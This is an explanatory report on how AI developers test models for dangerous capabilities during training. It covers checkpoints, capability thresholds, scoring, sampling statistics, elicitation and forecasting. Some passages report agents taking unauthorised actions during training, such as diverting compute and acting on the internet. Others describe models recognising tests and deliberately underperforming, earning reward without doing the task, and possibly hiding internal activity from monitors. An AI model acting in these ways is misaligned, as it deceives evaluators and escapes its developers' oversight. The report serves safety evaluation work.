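# Designing interim capability evaluations during AI training

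## What interim capability evaluations are and why they are hard

An interim capability evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on a model during training to find out whether it has gained an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems without human help. Developers use each result to decide whether to continue training as planned, continue under tighter security, or stop. These evaluations are less familiar than the tests developers run shortly before release. They are also harder, because the model keeps changing between tests and because tests often understate what a half-finished model can do.

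### Training, checkpoints and thresholds

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of connected processing units. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection and hold what the model has learned. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process, developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then makes the base model useful. It includes fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good outcomes and penalised for bad ones. Since early 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly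 from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a developer that tested only at the end of pretraining would miss much of the improvement.

During a run, the training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. Interim evaluation is possible only because testers can load a checkpoint onto separate machines and examine it while training continues. A look is a planned occasion when testers examine a checkpoint and someone makes a decision based on the result.

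The testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large AI developers that belong to this industry body, describes methods that take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to compare the model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more informative method tests for a bottleneck skill, one that experts think holds attackers back when they lack it. Laboratory technique is the usual example. The most realistic method simulates a large part of an attack. Novices work through a harmless stand-in for the real sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure the difference. The score always depends on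 elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, so poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

An evaluation score means little without a level to compare it with, so developers define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they are to strengthen their safeguards or halt development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Many of these thresholds are described in words, which testers must translate into scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.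 At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A developer can follow such a rule only by testing the model during training.

If testers wait for a model to reach the capability threshold, they learn of the danger only once it has arrived. Developers can get earlier warning by setting an alert threshold, a lower level that the model should cross first. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin. Developers can measure it in test score or in the training computation needed to take the model from the lower threshold to the higher one.

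### Why a test after training can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a developer can put the public at risk merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it privately. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly put the buyer at risk, so it makes sense to test them before sale.

One danger is that someone steals the model's weights. Whoever copies them has the model and can remove the restrictions that the developer would have placed on a public service. Every checkpoint is a full set of weights, so this risk begins well before training ends. It also continues if the developer halts training, because the developer still holds weights worth stealing, whereas withdrawing a public service ends the misuse that went through it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists encryption of checkpoints among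 the measures that protected the model's development.

Developers also use models internally before making them public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes this period as lasting weeks or months. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During this period, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue an unintended goal while working as an agent, taking a series of actions without step-by-step direction. A test scheduled just before release would come too late to catch either problem.

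Models can also cause harm during training. Reinforcement learning often lets a model run code and use tools, so its actions can have effects outside the training task. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent took unauthorised actions during reinforcement learning, including diverting computing power, and that the first sign came from security systems rather than training curves. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after one that it was training and evaluating took unauthorised actions on the internet. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not what it will do, so it would not necessarily have predicted either event, but developers can use it to determine how strong containment has to be.

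Some abilities need early testing more urgently than others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can address it closer to release. It makes exceptions for abilities that let a model act on its own or deceive its testers, and for those that a sophisticated adversary could exploit after stealing the weights. METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary, and objects only to relying on it alone.

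### The comparison with clinical trials

Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem. Results accumulate while a clinical trial runs, and if the new treatment proves far better than the old one, or harmful, continuing to the planned end means giving some patients what the investigators already have good reason to think is the worse option. Investigators therefore examine the data partway through, which is called an interim analysis. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials, gives the main reasons for stopping early as clear benefit, evidence of harm, and futility, which means that the trial is unlikely to meet its objectives. However, early results vary by chance, so investigators who look often and stop at the first impressive figure run a growing risk of mistaking chance variation for an effect. If they also choose the timing and the criterion after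 seeing the data, they can find support for almost anything they hoped to do. Investigators write the rules first to avoid these problems. Whitehead (1993), in *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials*, defines a sequential trial as one with a schedule of interim analyses in the protocol, which is the trial's written plan, and a predetermined rule for stopping. According to *Guidance for biostatisticians on their essential contributions to clinical and translational research*, a protocol should state the timing and number of interim analyses, the criteria for stopping, and the method for controlling both false positives and false negatives. *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, a guideline on the European Medicines Agency's website, deals with trials whose investigators may modify the design at an interim analysis, provided that they specified the modification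 beforehand.

A training run is similar. Evidence comes in over time, somebody has the power to stop, and the people in charge have strong reasons to continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer with that much at stake is surely as tempted as any investigator to explain away an awkward result, which is harder to do if the developer wrote the rules before the result existed.

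Interim evaluations differ from interim looks at a trial in a basic way. The treatment in a trial normally stays the same, so each look adds data about one fixed effect, whereas each look at a training run examines a different model, usually more capable than the last. A reassuring result on day 25 is therefore evidence about the model as it was that day. Detailed plans are also less suited to AI testing. Some developers write down their methods and scoring criteria before an evaluation, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that this may sometimes be undesirable, since testers often discover a test's flaws only while running it.

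### False alarms and missed crossings

Evaluators can wrongly conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, which is a false alarm, or that it has not, which is a missed crossing.

OpenAI's experience with Astra illustrates how much an alarm can disrupt development, although this alarm turned out to be correct. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's tests of the unreleased model could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week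 pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a hold on its largest planned run, and said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Not all of this was due to the test results, since OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents had attacked another company. The large run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

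If Astra had actually been below the threshold, whatever part of the delay the test results caused would have done much less good. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. A false alarm would have disrupted that work without a risk that justified it. Over time, repeated false alarms will also make staff more likely to dismiss later alarms.

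When an evaluation fails to detect that a model has crossed a capability threshold, there is no immediate harm. Training continues under safeguards designed for a weaker model. The weights are too lightly secured for what they are now worth to a thief, employees use the model freely, and the model may be able to break out of its training environment. Developers may never notice the error unless something goes wrong. If it does, the developer may lose its model and its reputation, but much of the harm can fall on people outside the company who had no say in the matter. The harm may also be irreversible, since a developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can resume a paused run from a checkpoint.

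This difference is a reason to tolerate more false alarms than missed crossings. OpenAI applied similar reasoning in August when it tightened security because it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability level. But false alarms still have to be limited, because a test that raised an alarm at every check would give the developer no information. Incentives are also a problem. The developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while outsiders may bear most of the losses from a missed crossing, so a developer that counted only its own losses would demand too much evidence before stopping.

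### An example run

For example, a hypothetical developer trains a model for 100 days at constant compute, so it has used half of the total compute by day 50. It plans five looks, each at twice the compute of the one before. At each look, testers give the current checkpoint 300 attempts at one dangerous task. The capability threshold is a 10% success rate and the alert threshold is 2%, so the safety margin is eight percentage points in test score.

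| Look | Day | Share of total compute | True success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1/16 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1/8 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 25 | 1/4 | 1% |
| 4 | 50 | 1/2 | 8% |
| 5 | 100 | all | 40% |

The true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could repeat the task without limit and bring out everything the checkpoint can do. The developer never sees that column and, at each look, must act on the number of successes out of 300 without knowing the results in the next row.

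A developer that evaluates a model during training must decide when to test, how to interpret the results, and who acts on them. Each test takes time and money, but a dangerous ability may appear between two tests. The results are hard to interpret because a handful of successes, or none, may reflect chance or poor elicitation as much as the model's real ability. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may separate the people who run the tests from those who act on them, and that the designated decision-makers typically have the authority to stop training and formal responsibility for the remaining risk. Those decision-makers still work for the company that pays for the delay, whereas many clinical trials take advice from a data monitoring committee that is independent of the people running the trial.

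## Why tests can miss an ability a model already has

A checkpoint can fail all 300 attempts at a dangerous task even when the model is capable of it, although inability is the simplest explanation. The model may complete most of the task each time but get no credit for partial progress, or it may succeed too rarely for a success to appear in 300 attempts. It may need a better prompt than the testers wrote, or it may recognise the test and hold back. Running more attempts corrects only some of these errors, so a developer that sees no successes has to work out what could have caused the result.

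### Pass/fail scoring and the emergence dispute

Researchers first encountered this problem when language models seemed to acquire abilities all at once. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the trend in the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score rose sharply at the model with 13 billion parameters, or weights.

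A failed test can easily mislead developers. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and proposed changing them. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the suggested architectural change, using about eight times as much training compute.

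In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly mostly because of how tests are scored. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the tester gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, the score is roughly p^L. As p improves steadily, the score stays nearly flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the improvement became smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance on the original pass/fail measure. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring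 rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps, including most realistic attacks. For example, a task might have 20 steps that must all succeed, where we assume each step's outcome is independent of the others.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Average steps completed before the first failure | Expected successes in 300 attempts |
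|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 7.9 | 36 |

Between the last two rows, the model's score goes from below the example run's alert threshold of 2% to above its capability threshold of 10%. It reaches the alert threshold at a per-step reliability of about 0.82 and the capability threshold at about 0.89. On a task like this, a gain of only seven percentage points in per-step reliability can use up a safety margin that looks comfortable in test score. The third column rises much more gradually, and a tester who recorded how far each attempt got would have seen progress long before the first complete success.

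The steps in real tasks are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the average reliability per step can mislead when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model completes 19 of the 20 steps 99% of the time and the remaining one only 1% of the time. It completes the whole task on 0.8% of attempts, although its average per step is 94%. If further training raises the weak step to 90%, the success rate rises to 74%, while the average rises by less than five points. Testers tracking progress on such a task need to look at the hardest step separately.

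Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, it has made only one small error by that count, but its answer is off by 7,000. A dangerous-capability evaluation would have a similar problem if it gave most of its marks for steps that anyone with a search engine could complete.

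Later experiments showed that scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested checkpoints from within training runs, whereas most earlier work had compared finished models of different sizes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of their twelve test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, so this finer score would have given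 a tester little warning at an early checkpoint.

Chance also affects whether an ability appears at a given model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on the same addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. At some sizes, the networks fell into two groups, with few in between: those that had learned to add numbers longer than the ones in training, and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one network at each size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score.

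Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Averages over many models can be smooth even if each model acquires the ability abruptly, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with others. A developer has only one large run, however, so cannot rely on the average. A smaller pilot run that never acquired an ability is also weak evidence about the full run, even if the data and method were the same.

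*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all of them. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes inside the model. Either way, a checkpoint's zero on a pass/fail test is weak reassurance, because the ability was already growing if the scoring produced the jump, and may appear soon after the test if the jump is real.

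Averaging over many tasks also hides jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a model goes through many abrupt breakthroughs at different times during training, so most of them disappear when researchers average all the data into a single loss curve. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show that individual abilities are growing smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which combining easy and hard questions into one score creates an apparent threshold that neither group has on its own. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, with questions separated by difficulty, and with different prompts before treating it as real.

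### Successes too rare to see

Even with perfect scoring, a test can miss an ability if the model succeeds only rarely. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 0.1%, testers who make 100 attempts will see no successes about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. They need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

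When p is small, solving that equation for n gives about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 3/n. If testers see no success in 300 attempts, they can rule out rates above roughly 1% at that level of confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

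In the example run, the developer would see no successes 97% of the time at the first look and 74% of the time at the second. The true rate is ten times higher at the second look, but the most likely result is still no successes. At the third look, the true rate is 1%, and the developer still has a 5% chance of seeing none. By the fourth, the rate is 8% and seeing none is practically impossible. So the developer could see no successes on day 25 and about 24 on day 50 without any sudden change in the model.

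A rare success matters more when an attacker can make many attempts. If a model's code breaks into a system 0.1% of the time, an attacker who can run the model cheaply and check the code automatically has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. Repeating attempts this way is impractical when checking each answer takes weeks of laboratory work. First-attempt and best-of-many scores therefore measure different things, and they can move in opposite directions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on the author's own small-scale training runs, reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's first-attempt success rate by about two percentage points. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points because its answers had become more consistent and less varied. A developer that tracked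 only the first-attempt score could miss that an earlier checkpoint was more useful to a patient attacker.

Running fewer trials can make a test more likely to miss an ability. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which ends a test once the estimated score is precise enough. A run of failures can quickly make the estimate look precise. By the rule of three, 60 failures in a row put the success rate below 5% with about 95% confidence, so a tester who wanted an interval five points wide might stop there. But a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 60 times in a row more than half the time. To correct for this, the tool treats its uncertainty as five times larger than calculated when the estimated success rate is under 1%, so it keeps sampling for longer. In the main validation, the tool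 removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials with little change to the scores. That validation didn't trigger the correction, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested the correction separately.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model may succeed often on one version of a task and never on another, in which case 300 attempts at a single version provide almost no evidence about the others.

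### Abilities that prompting does not bring out

These calculations use the success rate that the testers' own methods can produce. A network may already contain most of what it needs for a task and still fail because the prompt doesn't activate it.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, showed that small image generators can have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to reveal. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced the right picture after about 8,000 training steps (updates to the weights), and others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two stronger methods on the same checkpoints. One adjusted the model's internal representation of colour and size directly, and the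 other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for something bluer than they wanted. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

No method worked before that point, which suggests that the models acquired the ability at about 6,000 steps and that the interventions did not simply supply it. Park and colleagues also inserted the part of the finished model that processes prompts into earlier checkpoints. These checkpoints could then produce the right pictures from ordinary prompts, starting at about the same point in training as the stronger methods began to work. Later training therefore seems to have mainly taught the model to connect the prompt with something it could already do. In a third experiment, with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts failed throughout two million steps to produce one untrained combination, women wearing hats, although adjusting the model internally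 produced it much earlier.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a longer delay in a different kind of network. They studied grooking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network had memorised those pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data. For the next 8,000 passes it kept failing on new pairs, even as it was developing a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle. Its performance on new pairs suddenly improved only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as it discarded its memorised answers.

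The hidden ability grew gradually in Nanda and colleagues' network but appeared suddenly, even internally, in Park and colleagues' models. If large models resemble Nanda and colleagues' network, measuring their internals could give early warning of a jump in performance. But Nanda and colleagues could track the method as it formed only because they had already worked out how the finished network did the task, and they had no way to predict when performance would jump.

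Both studies also used tiny networks on artificial problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to the pretraining of large models. But it does report a similar order of events in language models trained on text. In one study, parts of the network that track grammatical relations formed before the model's score on a grammar test improved. So the evidence that ability can come before performance is reasonable, but the evidence for any particular estimate of the delay is much weaker.

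A language model's test results can depend on how the test is set up. The difference between what testers get out of a model and what the best available methods would get is usually called the elicitation gap. Berti and colleagues describe early experiments by Lu and colleagues on four model families and 22 tasks, in which nearly all the supposedly emergent abilities vanished when the prompt contained no worked examples. Berti and colleagues add that much stronger models have appeared since, which limits what those experiments imply about current ones.

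More recent work shows that elicitation can fail for mundane reasons. Zhao and colleagues took a small language model that already did well on a multiple-choice exam, randomised its final layers and trained it further with 80 different seeds. On one mixture of training data, a group of the resulting models scored close to zero because they were not producing answers in the required format. A model that knew nothing should still score about 25% by guessing among four options, so a score near zero is a warning sign. On most dangerous-capability tasks, guessing would score zero, so the same fault would look exactly like inability.

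In a 2026 example from school mathematics that Verma describes, the first version of a test cut the model off after 512 tokens, often before it had finished reasoning and reached an answer, and the results suggested that the model was broken. The same model scored 90.5% after Verma turned off extended reasoning, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and tightened the rule for extracting answers. In another comparison, an apparent gain of 16.7 percentage points from training became a loss of 23.6 points when Verma tested the same model with its reasoning mode on.

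These examples come from ordinary exams and mathematics, so they do not show how much a skilled team could add to a frontier model's score on a dangerous task. They do show that errors in the set-up can be larger than any plausible safety margin. Modest differences in elicitation also compound on long tasks. If better tools and prompts raise a model's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 per step, its success on the 20-step task rises about tenfold, and a checkpoint that seemed to be below the alert threshold turns out to be above the capability threshold. Testers are especially likely to underestimate a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining because it follows instructions poorly, so they have to prepare it before testing.

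### Training scores that lag behind ability

Reinforcement learning already produces a training score, which measures how often the model earns a reward on its training tasks. A developer who treats this score as a continuous capability test, and schedules a proper evaluation only when it starts to rise, may miss an ability the model already has.

Verma's runs suggest that this would be too late. The training score trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, which Verma attributes to the model reorganising internally before its score changes. Other signals moved earlier, including entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. The delay would be about 4% to 8% of a 1,300-step run, and one of Verma's runs lasted at least that long.

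Part of the reason may be that the training methods Verma used give the model several attempts at the same problem and reinforce whatever distinguishes the better attempts from the worse ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts per problem, all eight fail on about 92% of problems. The score can stay almost flat while the model learns from the few remaining problems. In one of Verma's mathematics runs, 70% of the training steps produced no usable difference between attempts, but the model kept improving through the others.

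The figure of 50 to 100 steps is a rough guide at best. It comes from one author's experiments on one or a few processors, with models far smaller than frontier models, and Verma warns that it is not a universal constant. To measure the lag, Verma recommends finding the shift in time that best matches the curve of training scores to the curve of scores on a separate test. This shows how far the training score falls behind the test. If the test itself falls behind the model's ability, for any of the reasons above, that delay adds to the lag.

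The training score can also overstate a model's ability. Verma describes a model trained to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward held steady at 0.50 while its accuracy on a separate test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because it was earning reward without answering correctly. A developer relying on the reward would have overestimated the model, which is less dangerous than underestimating it, but a score that can be wrong in both directions is a poor basis for deciding when to test.

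### Models that recognise a test

A sufficiently capable model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and behave differently as a result. If training has given it a goal that a high score would interfere with, it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can also score low without sandbagging, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to help with an attack gets the same score as one that lacks the ability.

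According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can, but testers have less reason to assume that it will behave the same way outside the test.

One response is to look inside the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists test awareness among the things auditors try to detect, both from a model's behaviour and with probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal activity. Deceptive reasoning may leave traces in that activity even when the model's answers look innocent. According to the survey, however, finding no sign of deception in one part of a network does not rule it out in the rest, and a model might learn to hide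 the relevant activity if it were monitored. In one comparison the survey describes, automated auditors with current tools for reading a model's internals did not clearly outperform those that only tested its behaviour. Internal checks can therefore add to the evidence, but they cannot yet certify that a model did its best.

The resulting error grows the more often the model holds back. Suppose the day-50 checkpoint in the example run, with a true success rate of 8%, recognises the test and deliberately fails on 90% of attempts. Its measured rate would drop to 0.8%, and in 300 attempts testers would see two or three successes on average instead of 24. They would probably detect the ability but would place the model below the alert threshold. If the model held back on every attempt, they would see no successes.

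### What more attempts can and cannot fix

Running more attempts is a complete fix only when a test misses an ability because the model rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time under the test's conditions, 3,000 attempts will probably include a success, and 10,000 almost certainly will.

Repeated attempts also help with pass/fail scoring, but inefficiently. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, so testers would need about 3,750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If they recorded how many steps each attempt completed, they could learn from a few dozen attempts that the model is making progress. Neither approach gives warning of an ability that really does appear abruptly, because there is nothing to detect beforehand.

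More attempts do not help if the prompt fails to bring out the ability or the model consistently refuses or holds back. They also cannot update a score from earlier in training if the model has since changed. In these cases, a larger sample can make the wrong answer look more certain. For example, if the software cuts off every response before the model reaches its answer, 3,000 failures put the success rate below 0.1% by the rule of three. That bound is correct for responses that are cut off, but a reader may mistake it for a limit on what the model can do.

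## Predicting an ability before tests can detect it

A developer that sees no successes in 300 attempts still wants to know when successes will start. To predict this, researchers choose a finer-grained measure than the pass rate, fit a curve to it across several checkpoints or smaller models, and extend the curve. The method's usefulness for a training run depends on how far they can extend the curve before its predictions become inaccurate. A convenient measure of this is reach, which is the compute at the predicted point divided by the compute of the most heavily trained model used in the forecast. In a run that uses compute at a constant rate, a method with a reach of two can use results up to day 25 to predict day 50.

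### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

Small models that score zero on a task often succeed once in many thousands of attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PassUntil based on this observation. For each question, testers sample answers until r of them pass an automatic check, then estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of answers sampled. r can be as low as 1 or 2. Hu and colleagues stopped at 100,000 answers per question, so they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

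These estimates can be extended to larger models using the finding that a model's loss falls as a power of its size. If the loss on every token of the correct answer shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, the probability of producing the whole answer is roughly exp(−cN^(−α)), with c a constant for the task. A plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is then roughly a straight line. Testers can fit this line to results from small models and extend it to predict a larger model's success rate.

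Hu and colleagues used results from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. They scaled the training text with model size, so the larger model took about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest one used for fitting. Their best prediction was a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, where the model scored 5.990%. On a second series of models, the errors ranged from about 2% to 19% of the true rate. For these predictions, they fitted each question separately and used the loss on reference answers to help with the hardest questions. Fitting a single line to the average of all questions gave errors of 9% to 21%.

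In the example run, the true success rates at the first two looks are 0.01% and 0.1%, so 300 attempts would probably produce no successes. Sampling until ten successes would take about 100,000 attempts at the first look and 10,000 at the second. If the resulting estimates are exactly right, the negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75 as compute doubles. If the line is straight when compute replaces model size, the same factor applies at every later doubling. Testers can repeat the calculation on day 25 with the two most recent looks, which give a factor of 0.67.

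| Day | True success rate | Forecast made on day 12.5 | Forecast made on day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 0.56% | already measured |
| 50 | 8% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 40% | 5.4% | 13% |

The day-12.5 forecast shows that the ability is growing, which two results of zero successes would not have revealed. But it predicts a success rate of 5.4% at the end of the run, well below the 10% capability threshold, while the true rate passes 10% on about day 53. Sampling error makes the forecast even less reliable. If testers had measured the first rate as 0.02% or 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for day 100 would have been 2.5% or 9.6%, respectively.

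The forecasts are too low because the invented success rate accelerates even on the double-logarithmic scale. Hu and colleagues found the same acceleration on five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns. On the other three, their smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples, which left too few points to judge. They also proved that if each step of a multi-step task follows its own straight line on this scale, improvement on the whole task should slow down, so a forecast would be too high. They suggest that acceleration occurs because a model can have several internal ways to reach an answer, and a better one takes over as the model grows. This explanation fits their curves, but they tested it only loosely.

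### The probability of the right answer

Testers can avoid this sampling by measuring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. This probability changes smoothly and requires only one pass through the model, but it is hard to convert accurately into a test score.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to identify which scoring steps weaken the relationship between training compute and measured performance. On one science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right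 or wrong reduced that share further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question, it gets the question right when the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, and wrong when it all falls on one of them. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option too, and these can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer. The errors don't cancel out over many questions.

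Open-ended tasks have no list of wrong options, but they usually have many correct answers, and the probability of one reference answer leaves out the others. Testers can therefore treat a rise in that probability as a reason to examine a checkpoint more closely, but they can't use it to predict the checkpoint's pass rate.

Researchers also disagree about how often benchmark scores follow a predictable trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. One commonsense test gave a clean trend in one research group's set-up and an irregular one in another's. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025)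 reports a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. These findings are compatible if some tasks scale predictably and others don't. But if a model still fails every attempt at a dangerous task, its developer has no trend to show which kind of task it is.

### Fine-tuning checkpoints on the task

Another approach is to make the ability appear earlier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, plotted accuracy against pretraining loss for checkpoints of public models. As Du and colleagues had reported, accuracy rose above chance only once the loss fell to a certain point. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints on examples of the task, accuracy began to rise in weaker models, and in still weaker ones when they used more examples.

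They described this shift with the formula E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants estimated from many fine-tuned copies. To predict when an ordinary model will start to improve, they set D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with results from 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

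All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss at the turning point. Snell and colleagues then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The reach was up to 4.3 on exam questions, 3.9 on school mathematics, 2.3 on grammar judgements and 1.9 on commonsense questions. They contrast this with the 1,000-fold reach OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities that smaller models already showed.

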